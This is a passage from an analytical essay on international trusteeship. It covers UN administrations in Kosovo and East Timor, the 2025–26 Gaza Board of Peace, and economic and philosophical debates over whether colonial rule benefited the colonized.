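In March 2004 news reports in Kosovo blamed Serbs for the drowning of three Albanian boys. Tens of thousands of people joined two days of attacks on Serbs, other minorities and the UN. Nineteen people died and about 4,000 fled their homes. The UN sent Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to review its policy of "standards before status", and that summer he concluded that it lacked credibility. He proposed focusing on a few urgent priorities and preparing for talks on Kosovo's status. In October 2005 he reported that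 progress on the standards was still uneven but recommended starting the talks anyway, and the Security Council agreed.

Eide had a good argument that more waiting would bring more violence. But Kosovo's Albanians could reasonably conclude that a riot had achieved more than the standards had in two years. The riot's main victims were Serbs, whom the standards were meant to protect. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and foreign governments supervised it until 2012. Serbia still does not recognize it.

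People whom the UN harmed in Kosovo had almost no recourse. From 1999 the UN mission housed about 600 displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians in camps on lead-contaminated land, and some families stayed for years. In 2016 the mission's own human rights panel found it responsible and recommended compensation. The UN offered a voluntary fund for community projects instead of paying the victims.

### The UN government of East Timor

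Indonesia had occupied East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, since 1975. In August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters there rejected autonomy within Indonesia and so chose independence. Indonesian soldiers and the militias they backed then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's buildings. That October the Security Council gave a UN mission all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice.

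Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the Brazilian who led the UN mission, at first consulted Timorese leaders but did not have to follow their advice. Jarat Chopra, who resigned from the mission in 2000, titled his account of it "The UN's Kingdom of East Timor". The mission spent more than $500 million a year, mostly on its own staff, troops and equipment. Timorese leaders complained of being excluded, and in July 2000 Vieira de Mello formed a cabinet with four Timorese and four foreign members. East Timor elected an assembly in August 2001 and became independent on 20 May 2002, less than three years after the UN took over.

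The handover was much faster than in Kosovo, mainly because voters had already settled the territory's status and Indonesia had accepted the result. The UN did not wait for the country to meet a standard of readiness. It left behind weak courts and a divided police force and army. In 2006, fighting between soldiers and police killed dozens of people, and about 150,000 fled their homes. Foreign troops returned, this time at the request of an elected government.

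The mission also negotiated with Australia on behalf of the Timorese over the oil and gas beneath the sea between them. Nauru's trustees never bargained for the Nauruans in this way. An earlier treaty between Australia and Indonesia had split the revenue from the shared area equally, but under the arrangement of July 2001 East Timor was to get 90 per cent. UN officials could bargain hard because the UN was not buying the oil.

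### The case for and against reviving trusteeship

Parker (2003) argues in *The Ultimate Intervention* that the UN should revive the Trusteeship Council and govern territories within a settled framework, because it was already governing them case by case through an overburdened Security Council. Parker, a former British intelligence officer and war crimes investigator, acknowledges that Article 78 of the UN Charter is a legal obstacle and considers amending the Charter.

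In *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued that collapsed states harm other countries through refugees, disease and terrorism, but that no single government wants to pay the whole cost of rebuilding one. They proposed that several countries and organizations share the work, with one state in the lead and clearer international coordination. Unlike the old empires, the new trustees usually want to leave as soon as they can. Fearon and Laitin feared that they would leave too early, and thought an early full handover was unrealistic in some countries.

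Their argument explains why other countries might pay for trusteeship. It gives less reason to think that trustees would govern well, since a neighbouring country that wants to stop refugees from leaving may accept a bad government that keeps order.

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, who had studied Bosnia for a European research group, compared the High Representative to a viceroy in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003). They accepted that he had needed exceptional powers against wartime leaders soon after the fighting. But they argued that his office kept using them for ordinary reforms after the emergency had passed, with the confidence of the liberal reformers who had once ruled India. They wanted him to stop dismissing officials and phase out imposed laws, and the Venice Commission made similar recommendations two years later. The comparison is limited because Bosnians elected their own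 governments throughout, and the High Representative did not tax them to pay for an army or send revenue home. It fits best on accountability, since Bosnians could not overrule the High Representative, just as Indians could not overrule the viceroy.

Bain sees trusteeship as resting on a belief that all peoples are moving along one path of progress, with some further ahead. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), he argues that treating adults as incapable of running their own affairs denies their equality as human beings, and that good results cannot make up for this. By this reasoning, even a perfectly administered Bosnia would have been wrong. The objection is powerful where a people has working institutions and the foreign ruler overrides them. It is less convincing for East Timor in October 1999, where there was no functioning government to override and the UN was carrying out what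 voters had chosen. The objection still gives a reason to return control to people before they meet their trustee's standards.

### The Board of Peace in Gaza

In October 2025 a ceasefire took effect in Gaza, which Britain had once ruled as part of the Palestine mandate. The next month the UN Security Council welcomed a Board of Peace as Gaza's "transitional administration" in *Resolution 2803 (2025)*. The American plan attached to the resolution names President Donald Trump as the Board's chair. A committee of "technocratic, apolitical" Palestinians from Gaza is to run daily services under the Board's supervision. The Council also authorized an international stabilization force to use "all necessary measures" to disarm armed groups, protect civilians and train Palestinian police.

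The Board's authority runs until 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts, and it must report every six months. It is to hand Gaza back when the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed" its reforms and can take control "securely and effectively". The Council did not say who would decide when this had happened. It also gave no single list of reforms, but referred to "various proposals", including Trump's 2020 plan and a Saudi-French one. After the reforms, the conditions for a path to Palestinian statehood "may finally be in place". Resolution 1514 had ruled out such tests of readiness in 1960.

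The American representative warned the Security Council before the vote that a vote against the resolution was a vote for a return to war. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) records China's complaint that "Palestine is barely visible" in the text. Guyana, which voted in favour, objected to preconditions for the Palestinian Authority "that are not measurable". Sierra Leone, which also voted in favour, said the Council could not make the Palestinian right to statehood conditional on a reform programme. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution, according to EBU Spotlight's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'* (2025). Hamas rejected it as international guardianship.

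The Board's charter, which member governments signed in January 2026, names Trump as chairman. He can be replaced only if he resigns or the executive board unanimously finds him incapacitated. Governments serve three-year terms but can keep their seats longer by giving more than $1 billion in the first year. The people of Gaza have no vote on these appointments.

By November 2026 the wider plan had stalled. The Board blamed both sides in its second report to the Security Council (Cornwell, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end the war*, 2026). Hamas had not disarmed, and Israel had not let the Palestinian committee enter Gaza. At the end of that month Israel agreed to admit a first "pilot" of the stabilization force, but gave no starting date and said reconstruction would have to wait until Hamas disarmed (Naharnet, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*,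 2026). Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's high representative for Gaza, told the Security Council that Israeli strikes were still killing civilians. He had agreements for troops from Morocco, Albania and Kosovo, which had itself been under UN administration (JNS, *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments*, 2026). On 2 December the Palestinian committee's head, Ali Shaath, still hoped to start work inside Gaza (JNS, *Gaza administrative committee welcomes stabilization force arrangements*, 2026).

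### What a fixed term and outside money change

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a decision, so a great deal depends on what happens if the Council decides nothing.

| Administration | Term | If nobody agrees on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | None | The High Representative's office continues |
| Kosovo | One year, then open-ended | The UN mission continues |
| East Timor | To January 2001, then renewed until independence | The UN's authority would have lapsed |
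| Gaza | To 31 December 2027 | The Board's authority lapses |

Russia could prolong the UN's mandate in Kosovo by blocking its replacement, and a small UN mission was still there in 2025. In Gaza, the Board's mandate will expire unless it is renewed, so China or Russia could end it with a veto, which gives the Board some reason to answer their criticisms. But the expiry date does not guarantee that Palestinians will govern Gaza afterwards. Somaliland's ten-year trusteeship had to end in independence, whereas the Board's authority could expire with Israeli troops still in Gaza and the Palestinian Authority still outside it. Israel's withdrawal has no deadline and depends on disarmament milestones that Israel, the United States, the stabilization force and the plan's guarantors are to agree on.

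Outside funding removes the profit motive that drove Leopold's agents to fill rubber quotas, because these missions cost their sponsors money rather than earning it. It also makes the administrators answer to donors. The Security Council called for a World Bank trust fund for Gaza "governed by donors". Taxpayers in Europe or the Gulf are no better placed to judge conditions in Khan Younis than Mill's English voters were to judge India. Donors can also lose interest, and the people who depend on the money cannot make them continue.

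Trustees could again profit in Gaza, though in a different way. Trump's plan promises a special economic zone and arrangements to attract investors, and says that redevelopment will benefit Gaza's people. Neither the plan nor the resolution forbids the Board's members, or companies connected with them, from investing there, although the rule against self-dealing would forbid an ordinary trustee from doing the same.

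## Did colonial rule benefit the colonized?

Colonial governments promised benefits, much as the Gaza plan does, and some scholars still defend those governments for building railways, schools and clinics. Whether they kept their promises depends on whether colonized peoples ended up better off than they would have been without colonial rule.

### Compared with what?

A colonial school benefited its pupils, but whether colonial rule benefited them also depends on what schooling they would have had without it. Economists call this imagined alternative a counterfactual. A rise in income or life expectancy under colonial rule is not enough to show that colonial rule was beneficial, because both rose in much of the world during the twentieth century.

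The answer depends largely on what would have happened otherwise. One alternative, which Vitoria had already pointed out, was trade without conquest. Japan opened its first railway in 1872, with British engineers and money borrowed in London, and stayed independent. If India could have done the same, British rule deserves little credit for India's railways. A defender of empire can reply that few African societies could have borrowed in London, and that a people who escaped British rule might have come under Leopold's instead. This is sometimes true, but the argument about Leopold defends British rule only by comparing it with a worse empire.

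### Gilley and Biggar

In *The Case for Colonialism* (2017), Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University, argues that Western colonialism was usually both beneficial and legitimate. He credits it with better public health, wider schooling, new infrastructure and the end of slave trading. As evidence that people accepted it, he points out that millions moved closer to colonial towns, used colonial hospitals and joined colonial armies, and that a few Europeans governed very large populations. He wants some poor countries to revive colonial methods of government or invite Western powers back, though only with their people's consent.

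Gilley rightly insists on a counterfactual, but his comparisons are weak. He suggests looking at countries without a significant colonial history and lists China, Ethiopia, Liberia, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Haiti and Guatemala. Italy ruled Libya from 1911 to 1943. France had ruled Haiti as a slave colony, and Spain had ruled Guatemala for centuries, although Gilley is mainly concerned with later empires. The better examples on his list support different conclusions. Thailand became richer than Burma, Cambodia and Laos, while Ethiopia stayed poorer than Kenya.

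His main case is Guinea-Bissau, where the rice harvest fell from a peak of 182,000 tons under Portugal to about 80,000 by 1980. Life expectancy rose by 0.73 years annually late in the colonial period, but by only 0.3 after independence. These figures count against the country's new rulers. But they compare the country before and after a long war that Portugal fought to keep its colony, and they cannot show what more decades of Portuguese rule would have done.

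Gilley's evidence of consent has a similar problem, because people can cooperate with a government they never wanted. The soldier Casement met near Coquilhatville, for example, re-enlisted willingly to escape the rubber tax.

Gilley's article appeared in *Third World Quarterly* in September 2017. Thousands of academics signed petitions against it, and 15 of the journal's 34 board members resigned. According to Times Higher Education's *Pro-colonialism paper outcry prompts author to ‘request withdrawal’* (2017), Gilley asked to withdraw it. Retraction Watch's *“Credible threats of personal violence” against editor prompt withdrawal of colonialism paper* reports that the publisher first answered that a peer-reviewed article needs grounds for retraction, but removed it after threats of violence against the editor. The threats have no bearing on whether Gilley was right, but his academic critics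 gave better reasons to doubt him. Good Authority objected that he ignored studies with better data. Duck of Minerva objected that he relied on skewed anecdotes, for example by using a magazine review to support his claims about the Mau Mau war in Kenya.

Nigel Biggar, a theologian at Oxford, read the article in 2017, according to ConservativeHome's *Colonialism* (2023). His book, *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* (2023), is more cautious. Providence's *Reckoning with Colonialism* (2023), a sympathetic review, says he examines the main charges against the British Empire one at a time, including racism, the seizure of land and economic exploitation. He concedes grave wrongs but denies that they were the empire's essence, and gives much weight to its campaign against the slave trade. He also doubts that anyone can add up such different goods and evils.

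In *Rewriting Colonialism*, Malik (2023) thinks Biggar excuses too much, and quotes a British officer who watched captured Indian rebels tied to cannon and blown apart in 1857. Alan Lester, a historian of empire, replied to Biggar in the University of Sussex's *On Colonialism* (2023) after the two had argued over nine examples of what Lester called misused data. Lester says Biggar admits some of the errors but does not explain why they all tend to justify or soften the colonial record. If the errors were merely careless, some of them should have hurt Biggar's case.

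### The drain from India

Tirthankar Roy, who endorsed Biggar's book, is also a leading critic of the oldest economic charge against British rule in India, that Britain drained the country of its wealth. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian scholar and merchant who won a seat in the British Parliament in 1892, collected his arguments for this charge in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901).

India usually exported more than it imported, which would normally bring a country gold or foreign assets. But foreign buyers could pay sterling to the British government in London for bills that Indian treasuries exchanged for rupees. Indian exporters therefore received their money from Indian taxes, while the British government spent the sterling on pensions for British officials, interest on loans, army costs and other expenses that it charged to India.

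The economist Utsa Patnaik estimated in 2017 that Britain had taken about $45 trillion from India between 1765 and 1938. She treated the export surplus as the drain and added 5 per cent interest a year up to the present. Most of the total is interest. At 5 per cent, £1 taken in 1800 grows to about £38,000 by 2016, but at 3 per cent it grows to only about £590. Drawing on this work, Oxfam estimated $64.8 trillion in January 2025 for a shorter period. Such totals depend so much on the interest rate that they give little indication of how much poorer Britain made Indians at the time.

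Roy objects that much of the money bought something useful, such as capital for railways, skilled staff and defence. A payment abroad is a loss only if the buyer gets too little for it. Most estimates of the yearly transfer are between 1 and 2 per cent of India's national income, and Roy thinks low farm productivity did far more to keep Indians poor.

He is probably right about the causes of poverty. But Indians never chose to buy these services, and their taxes also helped pay for British wars outside India. The government of India never had to show that Indians needed the services or that the price was fair, as a private trustee would have to if he hired his own relatives at a child's expense.

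### Settler deaths and modern institutions

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics partly for a 2001 paper on 64 former colonies. They argued that where Europeans died quickly of malaria and yellow fever, few settled, and colonizers designed governments to extract wealth. Where Europeans survived, they settled and demanded secure property rights and limits on government. The economists argued that both kinds of institutions lasted after independence and still affect income.

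Comparing rich and poor countries directly cannot establish this, because rich countries can afford better courts. The three economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects the supposed cause but has no other route to the outcome. Their instrument was the death rate of early settlers. Suppose two groups of former colonies look like this:

| | Few settlers died | Many settlers died |
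|---|---|---|
| Score for secure property today | 8 | 6 |
| Income per person today | $8,000 | $2,000 |

If settler deaths affect modern income only through institutions, two extra points on the institutions score quadruple income, so each point doubles it. But if malaria still weakens workers in the unhealthy colonies, and this alone halves their income, institutions account for only the remaining doubling. Each point then raises income by about 41 per cent (1.41 × 1.41 is about 2).

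Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson estimated that one more point on a ten-point scale of protection against expropriation multiplied income by about two and a half. They argued that malaria could not directly explain the difference in income, because local adults had more immunity than Europeans. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses their paper as an example and warns that the method would fail if some early condition affected both settler deaths and later wealth.

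The death rates are also in doubt. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates borrowed from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed labourers, bishops and soldiers, and soldiers die faster on campaign than in barracks. When Albouy corrected these problems, the results became unreliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, replied that he had discarded almost 60 per cent of the sample and coded campaigns inconsistently. They showed that limiting the influence of extreme death rates made their results stronger.

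Economists have kept testing the paper but have not settled the dispute. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) applied a new check and could not reject settler mortality as an instrument. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) used a more flexible method and found an effect close to the original. Neither result resolves Albouy's objection, because a better statistical method cannot correct a death rate taken from the wrong country.

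*Inference After Model Refutation* (2026) re-examines a related study that covered a larger group of 140 countries and replaced settler deaths with two language instruments, the shares of people who spoke English or another major European language. Together, the two instruments fail a test of validity. After the Nobel prize, the blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) relayed an economist's worry that data like these could support almost any theory. DeLong (2026), in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, reports that a colleague still teaches the 2001 paper to graduate students because it is "both incredibly strong and incredibly weak".

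Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that Indigenous peoples gained from good institutions. Australia, Canada and the United States are among the successes, and their courts protected settlers' property while officials controlled the land and wages of Indigenous wards. Average income in these countries today mostly reflects the incomes of people whose ancestors arrived after the Indigenous peoples.

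### A century of colonial rule on an island

James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote's *Colonialism and Modern Income* (2009) is more favourable to empire. They compared about eighty islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, and found that each extra century as a European colony went with roughly 40 per cent higher income today. They used wind patterns as an instrument for the length of colonial rule, because sailing ships depended on the wind and Europeans therefore reached some islands earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how promising the islands were.

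The result applies only to islands that Europeans colonized at some point, a limit stated in the paper. Several of the richest are still territories of France or the United States and receive money from them. On many Caribbean islands, most of the original inhabitants died after the Europeans came, and planters brought in enslaved Africans. High income there in 2000 can't count as a benefit to the original inhabitants.

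### Forced labour in Peru and Java

Comparing neighbouring villages on either side of an old boundary, as Lowes and Montero did for the Congo's rubber concessions, avoids some of the problems of comparing whole countries. Melissa Dell used this method in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 communities in the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Dell found that households just inside the area that had to send men now consume about 25 per cent less than those just outside, and their children are more likely to be stunted.

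Spain did not choose at random which communities had to send workers to the mines, so Dell had to concentrate on a stretch of the labour draft's boundary where the terrain was similar on both sides. People also fled the draft, which may have changed who lived on each side. The places outside the boundary were also under Spanish rule. Large estates grew up there, partly because Spain kept them away from communities that supplied the mines, and Dell suggests that their owners later obtained roads. Her estimate therefore measures how much more harm the draft did than another colonial system that also exploited Indigenous workers.

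Dell and Benjamin Olken found nearly the opposite for Java in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2020). From the 1830s the Dutch forced villagers there to grow sugar cane and other export crops. Dell and Olken compared the areas around 94 sugar factories with similar places that had the river and suitable land a factory needed, but where the Dutch did not build one. The areas near the factories are now richer and more industrial, with better roads and more schooling. Villages just inside the zones that had to grow cane for the factories also have more schools today than villages just outside.

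The difference makes some economic sense. Work at Potosí took men away from their villages, while sugar factories brought machinery, transport and other businesses to nearby villages. But part of the gain near the factories may have been activity drawn away from the comparison sites. A sugar industry also did not require forced labour, so the result cannot justify the compulsion.

### Railways and princes in India

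Dave Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* (2018) followed Indian districts from 1870 to 1930 and estimated that real farm income rose by about 16 per cent when a railway arrived. Railways might have gone to prosperous districts that would have grown anyway, so Donaldson also checked lines the government had planned but never built. He found no similar rise along them.

This is strong evidence that trains raised income in the districts they reached, in addition to their effect on famine. But Donaldson measured income per acre, which does not show how landlords and labourers divided that income. The government had also guaranteed early British investors a return of about 5 per cent, with Indian taxpayers covering any shortfall. An independent India might have built fewer lines or built them more cheaply.

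Lakshmi Iyer, in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), compared districts under British officials with those that Indian princes governed under British supervision. The British had tended to annex better farmland, so a simple comparison makes their rule look better than it was. But between 1848 and 1856 they also annexed states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and Iyer used these deaths as an instrument to correct for that bias. She found that British districts had no clear advantage in farming, and that they had fewer schools, health centres and good roads after independence.

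Her weakest point is that Britain took few states in this way, so a few unusual cases could change the result. The gap had also narrowed by the 1990s. Accountability may explain the gap, since the British sometimes deposed a prince for misrule, while Indians had no power to remove a British district officer.

### What the comparisons leave out

Dupraz and Rueda, two economists who work on colonial history, object to using such research to judge colonialism as a whole. They point out that Elise Huillery's study of French West Africa found more schools today in districts where France had spent more on education. All those districts were French, so she could not say how many schools they would have had without France. Similarly, Denis Cogneau and Alexander Moradi found that literacy rose faster in British than in French Togo, but their comparison of two mandatory powers cannot show how literacy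 would have changed in an independent Togo.

Colonial rule also changed places that Europeans never governed, through trade, finance and the threat of conquest. Siam, now Thailand, modernized partly to keep Britain and France out. Dupraz and Rueda cite Leander Heldring and James Robinson, who tried to estimate how Africa would have developed without colonialism. Heldring and Robinson concluded that colonialism had significantly held back development, but admitted how imprecise the exercise was. Dupraz and Rueda go beyond their own argument when they conclude that imposing rules on foreign territories is bound to fail.

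Timothy Conley and Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2025) warns that researchers can mistake an ordinary regional pattern for a colonial legacy if they treat neighbouring places as independent of each other. Such places are alike for many reasons, so a hundred neighbouring villages provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

The research is still useful for comparing policies. It gives good reasons to think that railways raised district incomes and that the mining draft did lasting damage. It provides much weaker evidence on whether Peru or India would now be richer if Europeans had never ruled there.

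### The people who lived under the rule

Nearly all these studies measure conditions long after colonial rule ended, and Java shows why this can be misleading. In *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism* (2022), Pim de Zwart, Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Auke Rijpma found that more people in Java died where the Dutch demanded more labour, probably from hunger and infectious disease. They estimate that mortality in the late 1870s would have been 10 to 30 per cent higher if the Dutch had not abandoned the system. The system could therefore have killed villagers in 1850 even if it left their descendants better off.

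Even if the total gains outweighed the losses, the people who benefited lived a century after the people who were harmed, and no later income could compensate a farmer who had died. A trustee who starved a child to leave more money to that child's grandchildren would have betrayed the trust, even if he invested the money well.

Direct evidence about welfare during colonial rule is mixed and often poor. Smallpox vaccination saved many lives in the colonies, and sleeping sickness campaigns saved others. Life expectancy at birth in India was about 32 years at independence in 1947 and had roughly doubled by 2000. The 1947 figure is a bad result after nearly two centuries of British rule in parts of the country. But critics of empire, like its defenders, need to compare colonial rule with what would have happened without it, because independent India had antibiotics and insecticides that earlier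 governments lacked.

### Would a net benefit have justified the rule?

Even if some colony did gain overall, colonial rule there would still be wrong according to Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, because even benign colonial rule creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. Colonizers typically imposed this association without consent and then denied the colonized an equal say in running it.

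Ypi does not base this on a people's ownership of its land. She thinks residents may even have a moral duty to reach fair terms with newcomers who need land or trade. But newcomers may not force them to agree, just as one person may not assault another to make her negotiate. Newcomers also may not trick residents into agreeing. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. The English text gave the Queen "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", while the Māori text promised the chiefs the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship".

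In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini agrees that colonialism was wrong for many reasons but doubts that Ypi has found another. She asks who would have a complaint if Sweden peacefully took over Canada and governed it justly, with equal votes for everyone.

If a takeover of Canada wronged individual Canadians because they never consented to it, almost every state would be colonial, since hardly anyone has consented to their own government. The wrong might instead be to Canada as a group with a will of its own. But if groups matter only because they serve their members, it is hard to see why outsiders should need a tyrannical state's consent before freeing people who want their help. Valentini allows that people may have an interest in living under institutions they can regard as their own creation, an idea she takes from the philosopher Anna Stilz, but she adds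 that a takeover would violate such an interest only where the existing society was already reasonably just.

Valentini's objection is a serious problem for Ypi's claim about all colonialism, but it does not justify colonial trusteeship. In the hypothetical case, Sweden gives the Canadians equal votes at once, whereas a colonial trustee withholds equal votes until it judges the people ready. Valentini also condemns that denial of equal status, but she thinks it is the same wrong a government commits when it refuses the vote to its own women.

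Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argued in 2025 that the fundamental wrong of colonialism was the belief that colonized adults were like children, unable to run their own lives. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that some terrible conquests did not depend on this belief. France invaded Algeria in 1830 after its ruler struck the French consul, and an insult from someone the French regarded as a child would hardly have been a reason for war. This counts against Agrawal and Buchanan's argument as a general theory of colonialism, but they still describe trusteeship accurately, since it begins with the assumption they condemn.

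Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they cannot rule out colonial government in advance. Weltman (2020), in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*, defends a related view, which he traces to the political theorist Charles Beitz. On this view, a people has a right to independence if independence would reduce injustice, and colonial rule is wrong when it is unjust overall. Weltman accepts the awkward implication that a just colony is possible in principle, and gives the example of Afghans who flee a famine and start a farming commune in Colorado. He thinks peacekeeping and temporary foreign administration can sometimes be justified in the same way, but he regards historical colonialism as plainly unjust.

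To justify colonial rule, even a simple consequentialist would have to show both that the colony did better than it would have done if left alone and that the ruler had no better option, such as sending doctors, lending money or trading without conquest. Empires seldom tried these alternatives first, so a colonial government that claimed to be doing good was usually guessing about what they would have achieved.

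## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ enough to suggest why trustees failed and what made them change or leave, but they cannot show what would have happened without colonial rule.

| Case | Who judged the people incapable | Who profited | Who could complain, and to whom | Who could remove the ruler | End date | How rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous wardship | Legislators, judges and officials | Settlers, guardians, and governments that held wards' land or money | Wards, to the officials in charge or to courts that mostly deferred to government | Voters, mostly settlers | 25 years for U.S. allotments, which officials could shorten or extend | Piecemeal, and parts of it continue |
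| Famine relief in Ireland and India | Officials who feared that relief would make people dependent | The treasuries, which saved money | Irish members, to Parliament; Indians, to the government that set the ration | Parliament in London | None | In India, independence in 1947 |
| Congo Free State | Leopold and his officials | Leopold and the concession companies | Villagers, to local officials | Nobody in the Congo; other governments could apply pressure | None | Belgian annexation, 1908 |
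| League mandates | The victors of 1918 | Mandatory powers, their companies and settlers | Inhabitants, in writing, through the government they were accusing | Never settled | None | Iraq's release in 1932; ten territories passed to the UN |
| Development and medical schemes | Planners, agronomists and doctors | Meant for British consumers and French industry, which got little | Farmers and patients, to the officials in charge | Governments and parliaments in Europe | None for the rule itself | Parliament cut the groundnut scheme; Mali inherited the Office du Niger |
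| UN trusteeship | The administering authorities | Some trustees, such as the U.S. military in the Pacific | Inhabitants, directly to the UN | The Trusteeship Council could only advise | Somaliland only, at the start | Independence, union or division, 1957–94 |
| South West Africa and Nauru | South Africa; Australia and its partners | White settlers; phosphate buyers | Inhabitants, to the League and then the UN; only states, to the Court | The UN dismissed South Africa in 1966 but could not evict it | Nauru, set late | Nauru in 1968; Namibia in 1990, after a war |
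| International administrations | Diplomats and the Security Council | Mainly nobody, though investors may in Gaza | Inhabitants, to the administrators or to bodies with little power over them | The Security Council or the sponsoring governments | East Timor and Gaza | East Timor in 2002, Kosovo by stages; Bosnia and Gaza continue |

The governed could not vote out their rulers in any of these cases. Over the century, their chances of being heard improved much more than their power to remove a bad ruler. Casement met a man in the Congo who expected a whipping if he complained about a stolen canoe. Fifty years later, Nyerere could put Tanganyika's case to the United Nations in New York.

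These cases are not a fair sample of colonial rule. They all left unusually good records, which governments tend to produce after a massacre, a lawsuit or an expensive mistake. Governments seldom held commissions of inquiry in districts where a competent officer vaccinated children and kept taxes low, or in some of the worst places, where no missionary or consul ever went. The share of failures here therefore does not show the share in all colonies. The cases also overlap. Smuts devised the mandates and led a country that abused one, and Bélime modelled his scheme on Gezira.

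### Bad faith, bad knowledge or missing accountability

Rulers may have failed their wards through bad faith, using talk of benevolence to hide what they were taking. They may have meant well but relied on experts who were wrong. Or they may have failed because they were unaccountable, so the people affected could not stop an error or abuse once it had started.

If bad faith was the main cause, harm should have occurred mainly where there was profit in it, and better information should have made little difference. If honest mistakes were the main cause, they should sometimes have hurt the rulers as well as the ruled, and officials should have corrected them once they saw the results. If accountability mattered most, similar rulers should have behaved better where somebody could stop them. The Osage guardians fit bad faith, and the groundnut scheme, which cost British taxpayers heavily, looks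 at first like honest error. Most of the other cases are harder to classify.

### One official, two famines

Richard Temple spent heavily to keep people alive in Bihar in 1874 but cut the relief wage in southern India in 1877. He knew more about famine the second time, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the cut. He did not keep the savings for himself either. His superiors, who worried about the budget, had criticized him for the cost of relief in Bihar, and the labourers who walked off the works in protest had no power over his career. The contrast favours missing accountability as the explanation, although Temple did answer to his superiors, and being accountable to the wrong people can be as bad as not being accountable at all.

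The complaint about cost was partly justified. Dreze attributes much of the cost in Bihar to moving and distributing grain, and to poorly targeted free and subsidized food. Roy would put more weight on how slowly officials learned that a harvest had failed. But officials in Bihar presumably had the same difficulty, and they acted in time.

The two famines also differed in size. Wikipedia's *Bihar famine of 1873–1874* gives an affected area of 54,000 square miles, about a fifth of the area of the southern famine. It also reports excess deaths in some neighbouring princely states and outlying areas, so the success was less complete than Bihar alone suggests. *Famines and Economics* (Ravallion 1996) lists poverty, weak infrastructure, an unprepared government and a relatively closed political regime among the things that make people vulnerable to famine. Southern India had all of these in 1877,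 and nobody can say how many deaths were due to each.

### Leopold's Congo and British Iraq

Of the eight cases, Leopold's shows the clearest bad faith. He kept the rubber quotas after missionaries told him about the killings, and he took the profits. Nobody had the job of checking his promises, whereas Britain had to answer questions about Iraq in Geneva every year and gave up control of the country in 1932.

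Britain wanted to leave Iraq because ruling it was expensive and a treaty had already secured most of what Britain needed there. The League's commission, which supervised British rule, was reluctant to let it go. Leopold had good reason to stay in the Congo while rubber was profitable. Profit therefore explains the difference between the two cases at least as well as oversight does. Oversight also failed to protect the Assyrians, because the commission accepted a British assurance in place of evidence.

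The Congo before and after annexation is a closer comparison, since the territory was the same. Under a minister who answered to the Belgian parliament, the government ended the rubber tax, but the wild rubber had nearly run out before Belgium took over. The government also went on forcing villagers to work. Accountability to Belgians probably helped the Congolese, though it gave them no control over the government.

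### Somaliland's date

The UN Trusteeship Council oversaw both Somaliland and Tanganyika in the 1950s. Their trustees considered both unready for independence, but only Somaliland had a date for it. A draft of the 1949 decision would have let the General Assembly prolong Italian rule after ten years, but a committee struck out those words, so Somaliland had to become independent by then whatever its condition.

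That condition was poor. Early in the trusteeship, Italy's representative told a United Nations meeting that the elementary schools had only about 2,000 pupils when the Italians arrived, and that Somaliland could not hope for a good secondary system by 1960. At the next meeting, another speaker doubted that the territory could overcome its difficulties by then, or perhaps even in a much longer time, without close cooperation from the UN and the Somalis (United Nations).

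Italy also served its own interests as trustee. *Reluctant Decolonisation*, a study of Italian secret activities in the Horn of Africa, describes how Italy got sympathizers into the Somali Youth League, a nationalist party, to make the party less hostile. Yet Somali officials ran every district by 1956. In Tanganyika, where Britain refused to set a date for independence, Africans still held few senior posts in early 1960.

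In 1959 the Somali legislature asked for trusteeship to end early. The UN General Assembly's *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland under Italian administration* (1959) agreed and declared that trusteeship had attained its "basic objectives", although a referendum on the constitution and changes to the election law were still to come. Because the end date was fixed, Italy had to prepare its successors but could not decide whether they were good enough to take over.

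This contrast is the best evidence for accountability, if a deadline counts as a form of it. Italy's motives were no purer than Britain's, and it had no special knowledge of how to build a state in ten years. British Somaliland, next door, had no deadline. Country Studies reports that it stagnated and that its people lacked the political experience of those in the trust territory, which caused serious difficulties when the two united.

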